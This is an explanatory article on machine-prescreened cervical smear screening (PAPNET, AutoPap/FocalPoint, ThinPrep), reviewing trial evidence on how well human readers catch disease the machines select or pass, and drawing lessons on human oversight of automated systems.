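# Human review of machine-prescreened cervical smears, and what it shows about human oversight of AI

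## What did the machines do, and what was left to people?

Cervical screening looks for changes in the cells of the cervix, the neck of the womb, years before they can become cancer. For decades it depended on people who searched glass slides through a microscope. In the 1990s several companies began to sell machines that did part of the searching. The machine scanned a slide and selected whatever looked most suspicious, and a trained person decided what the selection meant. Laboratories have since compared these machines with ordinary reading on hundreds of thousands of slides. This makes cervical screening one of the older and better measured cases of people reviewing a pattern-recognition system's output, and so useful to anyone who designs human oversight of AI. How far the results apply to AI depends on which part of the work each machine took over, which varied considerably.

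### The smear and the search

To take a smear, a nurse or doctor scrapes cells from the cervix and spreads them across a slide. The laboratory stains the cells with a dye named after George Papanicolaou, hence "Pap smear". A laboratory worker called a screener, or a cytotechnologist in the US, reads the slide first, looking mainly for cells with abnormal nuclei. Suspect slides go to a senior reader or a pathologist.

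The smear only identifies which women need a closer look. Pathologists confirm disease in a tissue sample, where they grade precancer as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) from 1 to 3. Most of the better studies count tissue-confirmed cases of CIN2+ (grade 2, grade 3 or cancer), which is the usual threshold for treatment.

A slide can carry tens of thousands of cells, and an abnormal slide may have only a handful of diseased ones. Willis, Barton and colleagues (2005) name slides with few abnormal cells as a significant cause of misses in any programme, in *Cervical screening programmes*, a review for the British National Health Service. Blood, mucus and debris can also hide the cells that matter. People easily spot a large object among small ones, but some precancerous cells are hard to find because they are pale and no bigger than the normal cells around them. Screeners also tire,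 and the British programme limited them to four hours of primary screening at a stretch.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased women whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom it clears. In one meta-analysis that Willis and colleagues cite, the Pap smear had a sensitivity of 51% and a specificity of 98%. A laboratory can raise sensitivity by calling more slides abnormal, but this lowers specificity. In an earlier pooling of 59 studies, the highest sensitivities, around 95%, came with a specificity of around 15%. Some misses are not the reader's fault, because the spatula sometimes misses the diseased patch and no abnormal cell reaches the slide.

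These percentages are less certain than they look, because doctors don't biopsy every woman with a normal smear, so the true number of women with disease is usually unknown. Trials often report relative sensitivity instead, which is the number of diseased cases one method detects divided by the number another detects in the same women. A value of 0.9 means the first method found nine cases for every ten the second found, regardless of how many both missed.

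Concern about missed cancers had already led the US Congress to pass the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988. The year before, newspapers had described laboratories that paid screeners by the slide and overlooked disease. Regulations under that law require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cases their screeners call negative. The sample must include both randomly selected cases and cases from women at high risk.

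The random part of such a recheck can catch only a small share of the missed abnormal slides. Suppose a laboratory has wrongly passed 100 abnormal slides. A random tenth of its negatives will contain about ten of them, and the second reader will miss some of those ten. There was an obvious market for a machine that could check all the negatives, or choose a tenth that contained more of the abnormal slides.

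### PAPNET: cell images on a monitor

PAPNET, made by Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, was an early commercial use of neural networks. A scanner turned the slide into a digital image, a grid of brightness values. Software then had to separate cells from one another and from debris, which proved much harder than capturing the image. Early programs in this field had looked for peaks in the distribution of grey levels, assuming that nucleus, cytoplasm and background would each produce one, but this assumption often failed. PAPNET combined simple image processing of that kind with a network trained on example images. Willis and colleagues point out that such a network is limited by the variety of its examples rather than by rules a programmer wrote.

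The machine produced a set of small pictures of the cells most likely to be abnormal. Most accounts give the number as 128 per smear, though Willis and colleagues give 164. A screener looked through the pictures on a monitor. If nothing looked suspicious, the screener classed the smear as negative. Otherwise, the screener read the slide under a microscope in the ordinary way.

PAPNET gave no diagnosis. Koss, Sherman and colleagues aptly call it an "interactive" instrument in *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*. PAPNET displayed its set of pictures for every smear, healthy or not, so nearly all the cells a screener saw were normal. Selection by the machine was therefore only weak evidence that a cell was diseased.

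A laboratory could use PAPNET for either rescreening or prescreening. In rescreening, a person had already read the slide and called it negative, so PAPNET could only add detections, along with some false alarms. If the network overlooked an abnormal cell, the woman was no worse off than before. In prescreening, people looked at the network's pictures first, and for most smears they looked at nothing else, so nobody saw the abnormal cells that the network had overlooked on those smears.

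### AutoPap: ranking whole slides

AutoPap, made by NeoPath of Redmond, Washington, sorted slides instead of cells. Its software measured features of each slide's image and scored the slide by how likely it was to contain something abnormal. The first version, the AutoPap 300 QC, selected slides for a second reading from those a screener had already called normal.

Its successor, the AutoPap Primary Screening System, processed slides before the human screener saw them and introduced a category of slides that no person would read. *PMA Final Decisions Rendered for May 1998* (1998), a US Food and Drug Administration list of device approvals, sets out the terms. The machine could mark up to 25% of the slides it successfully processed as needing no further review. It also had to mark at least 15% for a second manual reading. Laboratories were not to use it on slides they had designated "high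 risk".

Screeners read the remaining AutoPap slides in full, much as they always had, because the ranking did not show where on a slide to look. PAPNET took over most of the search within each slide. However, for as many as a quarter of women, AutoPap laboratories used no human reader.

AutoPap was later renamed FocalPoint, and the unread category became No Further Review. According to *MAVARIC*, a randomised trial in Manchester (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), the machine sorts slides for review into five ranked groups, with the most suspicious fifth at the top. It separates these from the No Further Review slides, slides with technical problems, and slides that require a full screen for quality control.

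### Guided screening: ten fields or 22

The third design directs the screener to selected parts of the slide. The machine scans the slide beforehand and stores the positions of a few fields of view, which are small areas as seen under the microscope. A motorised stage later brings each field under the lens, so the screener sees the actual cells with their neighbours around them. If any field looks abnormal, the screener reads the whole slide; otherwise the reading ends after these fields.

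Two products work this way. The FocalPoint GS ("guided screener") presents ten fields and keeps the older ranking, so a laboratory can still file up to 25% of slides unread. The ThinPrep Imaging System presents 22 fields and, as Kitchener and colleagues explain, gives slides no score, so it cannot be used to select any for filing unread, and somebody looks at every slide. The labelling for a later model in the same family, the ThinPrep Integrated Imager, requires a cytotechnologist or pathologist to examine the selected fields on every slide the machine screens (Hologic, 2023).

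Guided screening spread alongside a new way of preparing slides, called liquid-based cytology. The nurse or doctor rinses the sample into a preservative fluid, and a laboratory device spreads the cells on a slide in a thin, even layer with much less blood and mucus. In an English pilot, the share of samples unfit for reading fell from 7–8% to about 1%. The ThinPrep machine accepts only liquid-based slides coloured with the company's own stain, while FocalPoint GS also accepts conventional smears.

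### Approvals, mergers and withdrawals

The first two machines entered the American market as second readers. FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) records that the agency approved the device on 29 September 1995 for use only on slides that a screener had already classified as normal. According to FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996), PAPNET was approved on 8 November 1995 as an aid to rescreening negatives, in addition to the rechecks the law already required. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported that a year later the agency let the company advertise PAPNET as more effective than manual rescreening.

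FDA took longer to approve a machine as the first reader of slides. In September 1996 an FDA advisory panel recommended against AutoPap as a primary screener and asked for prospective studies comparing it with ordinary reading, according to The Gray Sheet. NeoPath then provided a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, described in Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. FDA approved the Primary Screening System on 5 May 1998.

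Neuromedical Systems, which made PAPNET, ceased trading in 1999, and a competitor, AutoCyte, bought the rights to the machine. AutoCyte then merged with NeoPath to form TriPath Imaging, which kept AutoPap and dropped AutoCyte's screening machine. By February 2002 AutoPap had been renamed FocalPoint. Willis and colleagues found no country that had adopted automated screening across a national programme, although a correspondent in Leiden told them that PAPNET still screened a quarter of all Dutch smears, years after Neuromedical Systems closed. Price was probably the main obstacle, since one AutoPap machine cost about £500,000 in Britain in 2001.

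FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, then made by Cytyc and now by Hologic, on 6 June 2003, according to its *PMA Final Decisions Rendered for June 2003* (2003). The guided version of FocalPoint was on sale in Britain by 2001 but took longer to be approved in the United States. TriPath withdrew its American application in 2005 after FDA asked for different data, FDAnews' *FDA Tells TriPath That New Data Is Needed for Device Approval* (2005) reported. FDA's *Medical Devices*, a quarterly list of approvals, dates the approval to 3 December 2008, by which time the medical technology company BD owned the product. BD had also taken over the approval for PAPNET, which FDA lists as withdrawn on 4 June 2009. More recently, FDA has reviewed Hologic's Genius system, which applies an AI algorithm to digital images of whole slides.

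Secondary accounts disagree about when AutoPap was approved. Much of the confusion probably arises because one application number, P950009, covers three rather different products: the 1995 quality-control machine, the 1998 primary screener and the 2008 guided system. FDA also didn't publish its notices of the two 1995 approvals until late 1996, so a writer who relied on the notices could easily be off by a year. It matters which version of AutoPap a study used, because the 1998 machine let some slides go without human review and the 1995 machine did not.

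### Where a case can get lost

Each design opens different routes by which disease can slip through, and one formula covers them all. For women whose slides do carry abnormal cells:

share of disease detected = (1 − share lying in slides filed unread) × chance the machine shows the abnormal cells × chance the person recognises them once shown

The first term concerns the share of disease in the unread slides, which should be far smaller than the share of slides left unread. A machine that files 25% of slides unread might leave 1% or 10% of the disease among them, and its value depends on how much it leaves there. The second term applies only to slides that someone reads, and the third only to cells that the machine has presented.

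| System | Slides filed unread | What the machine shows | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPNET | None | Usually given as 128 cell images | Pictures on a monitor, then the slide if any looks suspicious |
| AutoPap Primary Screening System | Up to 25% | The whole slide, so the second term is 1 | The whole slide |
| FocalPoint GS | Up to 25% | 10 fields | The fields, then the slide if any looks abnormal |
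| ThinPrep Imaging System | None | 22 fields | The fields, then the slide if any looks abnormal |

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory receives 1,000 slides with abnormal cells. The machine files 5% of them without human review, which misses 50 cases and leaves 950. It shows the screener the abnormal cells in 90% of the remaining slides, which misses another 95 and leaves 855. The screener recognises the abnormal cells in 80% of these and misses 171, so the laboratory detects 684 of the 1,000 cases, or 68.4%.

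With these figures, the largest loss occurs when the screener fails to recognise abnormal cells that the machine has shown. Abolishing the unread category would bring the total to 720. A machine that never failed to show the abnormal cells would bring it to 760, and a screener who never failed to recognise them would bring it to 855. Someone who knew only the total could not work this out, because the answer would still be 68.4% if the last two percentages were swapped, so that the machine showed 80% and the person recognised 90%. A trial that reports only how many cases each method found therefore doesn't show whether the machine or the screener was responsible for the misses. To find out, somebody has to go back to the missed slides and check what the machine presented.

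Such a check separates location errors, where the machine did not present the abnormal cells, from interpretation errors, where it presented them but the reader did not recognise them. The formula slightly overstates the misses from location errors, because a screener may stop at an odd-looking but harmless cell, read the whole slide, and find the real abnormality elsewhere. It also leaves out any later check, such as the quick second look that British laboratories gave to slides already read as negative.

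Neither kind of miss is the same as automation bias, a term from 1990s research on cockpit automation. It means using a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgement, and so repeating the machine's errors. One of its two forms is the omission error, which is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. The clearest case in cytology would be a screener who is supposed to read a whole slide but reads it less carefully because the machine ranked it low. Missing abnormal cells outside the ten or 22 fields is a less clear case. The laboratory's procedure required the screener to stop after the last field, so the miss is not evidence that the screener tends to defer to the machine.

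A commission error occurs when a person follows a machine's wrong output, such as when a screener calls a harmless cell abnormal because the machine selected it. The detection formula leaves out these errors because it includes only women who have disease. Commission errors affect healthy women, lowering specificity and causing unnecessary referrals.

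## What happened when people judged smears from PAPNET's images?

Screening with PAPNET's images could miss disease at three points. The machine might not display the abnormal cells (a location error), or the screener might dismiss abnormal cells that it did display (an interpretation error). If the screener referred the smear, a pathologist might still wrongly judge it normal. Most PAPNET studies counted only the final results, but some recorded enough detail to show where disease was missed.

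The studies grade smears by how abnormal the cells look. "Atypical" or "borderline" cells look unusual but may not be a sign of disease. Low-grade changes often clear up without treatment. High-grade changes correspond roughly to CIN2 and CIN3.

### Re-reading smears that people had already passed

Timothy O'Leary and colleagues at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology in Washington used PAPNET to recheck 5,478 smears from Air Force members and their dependents. First readers had called all of them normal or benign. *Studies show mixed results for Papnet* (1998) reports that the people who judged PAPNET's images sent 1,614 slides, or 29%, for further review. They cleared the other 71% from the images alone.

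Most of the slides that went back to the microscope did so because the pictures showed no endocervical cells. These cells come from the canal of the cervix, and their presence suggests that the sample reached the area where most cervical cancers start. Chang and Blank, who reviewed the study for the cancer information site OncoLink, report that 1,166 slides went back for this reason. Under the microscope, 22% of these slides did have endocervical cells, which the pictures had left out. The other 448 slides went back because they had too few cells, were hard to interpret or seemed to contain atypical cells.

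In the end, the reviewers reclassified six smears, or one in 913. Five had atypical squamous cells and one had atypical glandular cells. The woman with the glandular cells turned out to have a low-grade lesion, and the re-reading found no high-grade disease. Most of the drop from 448 slides to six was probably legitimate, since a competent laboratory misses abnormalities in few of the smears it passes. O'Leary's team put the cost of each extra atypical result at between $5,825 and $33,781.

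A large private laboratory in Sydney had a higher yield when it used PAPNET to recheck every smear its screeners had passed between January and September 1995 (Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt, 1996, *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service*). It reclassified 266 of the 54,658 smears as abnormal, or one in 205. Most of these were low-grade, and 17 were high-grade. This raised the laboratory's count of abnormal smears by 7%, whereas PAPNET's maker claimed increases of up to 30%.

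Biopsies confirmed 15 of the 17 high-grade results. They also showed high-grade disease in seven women whose smears had been classed as atypical or low-grade in the PAPNET reading. The re-reading had brought those seven smears back to attention, but people had graded them too low. Altogether the laboratory found 22 confirmed high-grade lesions that its first readers had missed, about one for every 2,500 smears it re-read and one for every twelve it reclassified.

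Koss and colleagues reported a much larger effect. They took 487 smears that ten laboratories had called negative, from 228 women who later proved to have high-grade precancer or invasive cancer. PAPNET readers found abnormal cells in 98 of these smears, which came from 72 of the women (31.6%). Without the debatable atypical categories, the figure was 44 women (19.3%). A PAPNET reading could therefore have given perhaps one woman in five a clear earlier warning. The study doesn't show whether the sample, the machine or the readers were responsible in the other cases.

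The team also re-read 9,666 ordinary negative smears for comparison and found low-grade or high-grade changes in 127, or one in 76. That is about three times the Sydney rate for the same grades. Koss and colleagues calculated that PAPNET found 5.1 times as many missed abnormalities as the laboratories' usual quality checks, but they compared it with the laboratories' past records, not with a second manual reading of the same smears. Readers in a study of missed cancers are likely to be unusually alert, which could explain some of the difference.

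By contrast, in a very small Greek study of archived smears that Willis and colleagues tabulate, two cytologists judged PAPNET's pictures of 24 smears that had originally passed as negative. Four of the smears came from women with high-grade disease or cancer. The cytologists did not recognise any of the four, and neither did a screener who re-read the slides under a microscope.

### What people did with the suspicious pictures

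In the Sydney laboratory, a cytologist who suspected a cell on the monitor checked it under the microscope. If it still looked significantly atypical, someone re-read the whole slide, and any abnormality then went to a pathologist. A cytologist reviewed an average of 126 PAPNET smears a day, of which about five needed a complete re-reading and about one reached the pathologist. People rejected nearly all of the suspicions that the pictures raised, as they should have, since nearly all the smears were healthy. But the checks also meant that several people in turn had to recognise a real abnormality.

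Farnsworth and colleagues tested this process on a random sample of 1,022 smears that manual screening had flagged as abnormal. They mixed these in with other smears and didn't tell the PAPNET readers which they were. The readers caught all 122 high-grade smears and both cancers, but they called 98 of 807 low-grade smears and 14 of 91 atypical ones negative, 112 in all. In rescreening, such misses do no harm, because a person has already reported the abnormality. If PAPNET had been used for the first screening, those 112 women would have received a normal result. Some of them may well have been healthy, since manual screeners also overcall low-grade changes.

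A Barcelona study shows more clearly the difference between noticing a cell and grading it. *Rescreening of atypical cervicovaginal smears using PAPNET* (Lerma and colleagues, 1998) covered 163 smears that a laboratory had called atypical, from women who had all since had their cervix examined. Eleven of the women had high-grade disease. Readers who saw only PAPNET's images called all 11 smears at least atypical, so the machine had displayed something suspicious in every one. They recognised seven as high-grade, while people who re-read the smears manually recognised five. However, the image readers cleared only 37.5% of the women without high-grade disease.

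Some misses started with the machine or the slide. In *PAPNET*, Kocjan, McGloin and colleagues (1997) had four people judge the same material, and they missed three high-grade smears. The authors attributed this to poor-quality smears with very few abnormal cells, and pointed out that no scanner can select cells that are absent or hidden.

### PAPNET as the first reader

The main British test was the PRISMATIC trial, which the National Health Service sponsored in 1997. In *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears*, Bosanquet and colleagues (1999) report that laboratories read 21,700 routine smears both with PAPNET and conventionally. An independent expert then reviewed 2,906 smears with an abnormal result and 298 with a negative result. PAPNET-assisted screening identified 82% of abnormal smears and conventional screening identified 83%. Specificity was 77% with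 PAPNET and 42% without it, which looks like a large advantage.

The gap in specificity comes mostly from how the team chose smears for review. About nine in ten of the reviewed smears were chosen because somebody had called them abnormal. The healthy smears in that group were therefore mainly false alarms, and the thousands that both methods had correctly cleared had little effect on the figures. Willis and colleagues recalculated the figures for the whole set of smears and found a real but much smaller difference. For detecting moderate or worse changes, with any result of borderline or above counted as a detection, specificity was 92.2% with PAPNET and 90.1% without it.

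PAPNET readers also reported fewer borderline and mild abnormalities, 1,460 compared with 1,857. Seeing pictures that the machine had selected for looking suspicious did not lead them to call more smears abnormal.

Willis and colleagues' recalculations let us distinguish smears that readers overlooked from those they noticed but graded too low. The table gives the share of high-grade cases that reached each level of report in PRISMATIC and two earlier studies, each of which compared PAPNET with ordinary microscope reading on the same slides. The PAPNET figure comes first.

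| Study | High-grade cases | Called borderline or worse | Called low-grade or worse | Called high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMATIC, England | 582 | 90.7% / 90.8% | 83.2% / 82.5% | 65.9% / 64.3% |
| Guanacaste, Costa Rica | 114 | 86.0% / 79.8% | 60.5% / 76.3% | 49.1% / 67.5% |
| Utrecht, Netherlands | 325 | Not calculable | 61.5% / 63.4% | 19.7% / 14.5% |

In PRISMATIC, the two methods gave almost identical results at every level. Readers passed about 9% of the high-grade smears as negative and graded another quarter as borderline or mild. Undergrading a smear is less serious than passing it, because a woman with a borderline result comes back for another test.

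The 9% figure depends heavily on a single smear. To estimate how many cases both methods had missed, the trial used the random sample of 298 negatives, which contained one smear with moderate or worse changes. Scaled up to roughly 16,000 negatives, that gives about 55 missed cases, which is almost all of the estimated misses in either arm. Two such smears in the sample would have roughly doubled the estimated misses, and zero would have left almost none. PRISMATIC is therefore poor evidence of how much disease both methods missed, though it is good evidence that they performed alike.

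The Costa Rican results were different. Sherman and colleagues sent 7,323 slides to New York, where a senior American screener judged the pictures and read the suspicious slides in full. Costa Rican staff read the same slides in the ordinary way. Of the 114 high-grade cases, the PAPNET arm passed 16 as negative and the conventional arm passed 23. But the PAPNET arm graded another 42 as abnormal but below high-grade, compared with 14 in the conventional arm. So in most of the 58 high-grade cases that the PAPNET arm missed or under-graded, the pictures had already led somebody to the slide.

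PAPNET may not have caused this, since the people differed as well as the method. The American and Costa Rican readers may have used different thresholds between grades. The pathologist who oversaw the PAPNET arm also seems to have decided the final correct diagnosis, which Willis and colleagues regard as a serious weakness. This would more likely have biased the results in PAPNET's favour than against it.

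The Utrecht study avoided the problem of different readers by using the same four screeners for both methods. Doornewaard and colleagues chose 6,063 old smears and used a national pathology archive to see which women developed CIN3 or cancer over seven years. Few studies have followed women with negative smears so thoroughly. Neither method did well, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. The low percentages partly reflect the long follow-up, since some lesions probably did not exist at the time of the smear. The stains had also faded when the screeners re-read the slides in 1995.

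Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues compared the two methods on 21,747 smears in *A randomized crossover trial of PAPNET for primary cervical screening* (2004). A panel of two pathologists, who did not know the earlier results, reviewed only the 372 smears on which the methods disagreed. PAPNET detected four more high-grade smears and gave two more false alarms. Its sensitivity was 1.29 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points lower to 8 points higher. Reviewing only the disagreements is an efficient way to compare two tests, but the panel never saw smears that both methods wrongly passed.

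### Following women until cancer appeared

Cancer registries can reveal missed cases that a panel of pathologists never sees. If one method labels more diseased smears negative, more of the women it cleared should later develop cancer.

Willis and colleagues describe an early trial in Leiden that assigned 245,527 smears to PAPNET and 109,104 to ordinary reading between 1992 and 1997. The laboratory recorded 52 squamous cancers in the PAPNET group (0.021% of smears) and 19 in the other (0.017%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial report gave no details of how the laboratory had randomised the smears, and the median follow-up was only about three years.

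Finland ran a larger and better experiment inside its national programme, randomly allocating a third of the invited women to automation-assisted reading and the rest to conventional reading. The automated system was PAPNET, according to a doctoral thesis on the experiment (*Uusien seulontamenetelmien satunnaistettu arviointi suomalaisessa kohdunkaulasyövän väestöseulontaohjelmassa*). Nieminen, Kotaniemi and colleagues found similar rates of biopsy-confirmed disease in the two groups after 330,445 smears (*A randomised public-health trial on automation-assisted screening for cervical cancer in Finland*, 2005). With more years of data, Nieminen, Kotaniemi-Talonen and colleagues found 11% more confirmed precancers in the PAPNET group, with a confidence interval from 2% to 21% (*Randomized evaluation trial on automation-assisted screening for cervical cancer*, 2007). They noted that studies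 without randomisation had reported bigger gains.

Finding the extra precancers made no visible difference to cancer risk. Anttila, Pokhrel and colleagues (2010), in *Cervical cancer patterns with automation-assisted and conventional cytological screening*, followed 503,391 invited women for an average of 6.3 years. The risk of cervical cancer was the same in both groups (relative risk 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.29).

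The most relevant comparison for missed disease is among women whose first test was negative. Their relative risk with PAPNET was 1.08 (interval 0.76 to 1.51). Cervical cancer is so rare in Finland that even a study of half a million women could not rule out a modest difference in either direction, but a large increase in missed cancers looks unlikely. This is probably the strongest evidence that people in a country with an experienced, well-organised programme could screen about as safely from PAPNET's images as from whole slides.

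### How much the microscope added

PAPNET's pictures left out much of what a screener normally uses, including the rest of the slide. In *Neural network-based screening (NNS) in cervical cytology*, Kok, van der Schouw and colleagues (2001) tested whether this mattered. They had readers diagnose 985 cases from the pictures alone, including 192 from women with precancer or cancer. The cases came from an earlier study in which readers had judged PAPNET's pictures and used the microscope for some of the cases.

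The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a more abnormal result than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect reading 100%. For high-grade results, readers scored 81% from the pictures alone and 78% with the microscope available, a difference well within the margin of error. For low-grade results, they scored 75% from the pictures and 81% with the microscope, a statistically significant difference.

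Readers also called more cases severely abnormal from the pictures alone, and more cases low-grade with the microscope. Going back to the slide therefore seems to have made them more inclined to give lower grades, as well as better at recognising mild disease. This fits the Costa Rican results, where readers noticed many high-grade smears but then gave them lower grades, although neither study tested that explanation directly.

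In practice, few laboratories stopped using the slide altogether. In PRISMATIC, a screener spent an average of 1.4 minutes on the pictures, compared with 7.4 minutes on a full first reading. Smears that looked negative then had a brief check under the microscope, which took another two minutes. With all the stages included, PAPNET cut the average time per smear from 10.4 minutes to 3.9. The sensitivity figures above apply to the first reading, so they do not include whatever this later check caught.

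PAPNET saved much more time in some studies than in others. The Sydney cytologists worked three to four times faster with it, and O'Leary's team also found a threefold difference. But in a study by Troni and colleagues, which Willis and colleagues also tabulate, two experienced cytologists took 3.8 and 4.0 minutes per smear with PAPNET, compared with 4.5 and 4.8 without it. They had trained with the manufacturer, so a lack of training probably doesn't explain why they saved so little time.

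### Readers disagreed about the same pictures

The Sydney cytologists differed widely in how far they trusted PAPNET's images. Some sent only 10% of smears for a check under the microscope, while others sent 90%, even though they used the same machine and judged the same kind of smears. Farnsworth and colleagues do not say whether the readers who checked more slides also found more disease, so we can't tell whether the extra checking was worth the time.

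Kocjan and colleagues found that experience with PAPNET mattered. Their four readers had used the system for between six months and a few years. The best agreement was between two readers from the same laboratory. Readers agreed with the correct diagnosis most often on smears that were clearly negative or clearly high-grade. The authors concluded that PAPNET reduced fatigue, but that people still made subjective judgements twice, first about the images and then about the cells under the microscope.

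Bergeron, Masseroli and colleagues (2000), in *Quality control of cervical cytology in high-risk women*, used a design that can isolate the effect of experience. Two screeners new to PAPNET judged its pictures of 3,097 negative smears from women with a history of cervical abnormalities, and then an expert judged the same pictures. Any disease the expert found in pictures the newcomers had dismissed counted as an interpretation error. Most PAPNET studies had only one round of image reading, so they could not separate interpretation errors from location errors.

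Several teams measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two readers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Mitchell and Medley (1998), in *Differences between false-negative and true-positive Papanicolaou smears on PAPNET-assisted review*, examined whether screeners agreed on which individual pictures were abnormal. Willis and colleagues report kappas of 0.41, 0.56 and 0.62 for three studies by Mitchell and Medley in Victoria, Australia. The lowest came from the collection most like routine work, in which only 1.7% of smears were abnormal. Kappa tends to fall when one answer is very rare, so the readers were not necessarily worse there, but agreement in mostly abnormal collections is a poor guide to everyday screening.

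Screeners also disagreed when they used the microscope. When the Utrecht group had its screeners read 1,996 smears twice by each method, kappa between different screeners was 0.69 with PAPNET and 0.72 with the microscope. In a Zurich study, smears went through PAPNET twice and a different pathologist read the second set of images. Agreement was much lower, with a kappa of 0.34, but some of the disagreement may have arisen because the scanner selected different cells the second time. The Finnish doctoral thesis also found that performance varied widely between laboratories but hardly at all between PAPNET and conventional reading.

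### How the study designs affected the results

Many researchers added abnormal smears to their test sets because a natural sample contains so few. Halford and colleagues (1997), in *Quality assurance in cervical cytology screening*, mixed 20 difficult smears into 1,000 negatives. Troni and colleagues put 81 missed smears into a set of 1,000. This seeding saves a lot of work, but it can make readers look better than they would be in practice, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. A reader who finds an abnormality every dozen slides is constantly reminded what to look for. Seeding affects ordinary microscope reading too, so a seeded study can still compare it fairly with PAPNET while overstating how well both would do.

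Re-reading archived smears creates a different problem. Doornewaard and colleagues (1997), in *Negative cervical smears before CIN 3 carcinoma*, used PAPNET on 46 negative smears from women who later developed CIN3 or cancer. Readers who know they are examining such a collection have good reason to suspect every slide, whereas readers in routine rescreening know a colleague has already passed the smear and may expect to find nothing.

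The comparison is especially unfair when researchers set a careful PAPNET re-reading against the original diagnosis, which a screener made during an ordinary working day. Willis and colleagues insisted that both methods be tested on the same slides under the same conditions. Nineteen of the 28 recent PAPNET studies they considered failed that requirement. Such studies can show that overlooked cells were visible on a slide, but not that PAPNET was the reason someone found them, because an equally attentive reader with a microscope might have done as well.

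Even the larger studies had few tissue diagnoses. The Sydney study had biopsy or similar follow-up results for only 52 of the 266 reclassified smears, because the laboratory recommended further examination for just some of the women, and others had not yet had it or could not be traced. PRISMATIC and Irwig's trial relied mainly on experts re-examining the smears. An expert can correct another reader's judgement of the visible cells, but cannot detect disease if no abnormal cells reached the slide. Experts may also share the habits of the people they are checking, particularly in how they separate borderline from low-grade smears.

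The influence of commercial interests is harder to judge. The Sydney researchers declared no financial link to the manufacturer, and the 7% gain they found was far below the manufacturer's claims. Willis and colleagues classed PRISMATIC and the Utrecht study as independent, and both found the two methods about equal. Yet the Costa Rican study, which they classed as industry-sponsored, had the worst result for PAPNET on high-grade smears, so sponsorship did not reliably lead to favourable results. Selective publication may have distorted the evidence more. Willis and colleagues found 13 unpublished British studies of automated screening, two of which seemed about as rigorous as the published work they had accepted.

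## What was in the slides that the machine passed?

Unlike PAPNET, AutoPap (later FocalPoint) left some slides with no human reader. To estimate how many abnormal slides the machine passes, researchers have had people read the passed slides anyway, and have followed the women to see who later turned out to have disease.

### How FocalPoint ranks slides

According to *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* in Oncology News International, the machine scans the whole specimen at low power to map its surface, then sends an image of each field to computers for analysis. The results determine how the slide ranks against others. FocalPoint puts the lowest-ranked slides in No Further Review and numbers the five review groups from 1 (most suspicious) to 5 (least suspicious).

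The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported that an FDA advisory panel voted 8–0 in January 1998 to recommend approval with conditions. The approval excluded "high-risk" slides, which, according to Oncology News International, include those from women with earlier abnormal results, HIV infection or worrying bleeding, and any others that the laboratory's own procedures single out for closer reading. FDA kept the exclusion when it extended the approval to liquid-based slides, according to the text on PubAnnotation.

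The restriction makes sense because a woman's risk after a low rank depends on her risk before it. Suppose a No Further Review result means her chance of disease is a tenth of what it was before. A woman who began with a 1% chance would be left with 0.1%, which a screening programme might accept, but one who began with 10% would be left with 1%, about the same as an average woman's chance before her test.

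### What the Manchester trial found

The best measurement comes from MAVARIC, in which screeners read 48,271 slides both manually and with a machine's help. They found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ with the machine. FocalPoint processed about half of these slides. The manual readers examined the slides it passed in full, without knowing the machine's result. Kitchener and colleagues could retrieve the machine's ranking for 20,882 slides but not for another 2,522.

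FocalPoint had marked 4,569 of the 20,882 slides (21.9%) as No Further Review. These held 10 of the 321 known CIN2+ cases, or 3.1%. One was an early invasive cancer, one was a glandular cancer or its precursor, two were CIN3 and six were CIN2. A random selection of the same number of slides would have held about 70 cases.

Some of the slides came from women whose tests were not routine, such as those attending a colposcopy clinic, where a doctor examines the cervix under magnification. The table gives results for all slides and for the routine slides alone.

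| Risk group | CIN2+ / all slides | Share of all CIN2+ | CIN2+ / routine slides | Share of routine CIN2+ | Routine cases per 1,000 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Further Review | 10 / 4,569 | 3.1% | 2 / 3,740 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 5 (least suspicious) | 18 / 3,474 | 5.6% | 9 / 2,910 | 4.1% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 18 / 3,303 | 5.6% | 12 / 2,745 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 29 / 3,270 | 9.0% | 20 / 2,717 | 9.0% | 7.4 |
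| 2 | 41 / 3,238 | 12.8% | 27 / 2,708 | 12.2% | 10.0 |
| 1 (most suspicious) | 205 / 3,028 | 63.9% | 152 / 2,411 | 68.5% | 63.0 |

Among the routine slides that the machine passed, one in 1,870 had known CIN2+. Kitchener and colleagues called the category "very reliable" and calculated that laboratories would miss less than 1% of CIN2+ cases if they used it only for routine samples. However, that figure is based on just two missed cases out of 222. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 3.2% of cases, or from one case in about 15,000 passed slides to one in about 520. The ranking clearly works, since a random selection would have contained about 48 cases, but the trial was too small to estimate the miss rate precisely.

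The non-routine slides support FDA's restriction. FocalPoint passed 829 of them, and eight came from women with CIN2+, or one in 104. That is about 18 times the rate in passed routine slides. CIN2+ was only about twice as common overall among women with non-routine slides, so FocalPoint also seems to have ranked their slides less accurately. The numbers are small, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference. FocalPoint passed almost the same share of slides in both groups, 22.7% and 21.7%, so laboratories cannot rely on it to pass fewer slides from high-risk women and have to remove those slides themselves.

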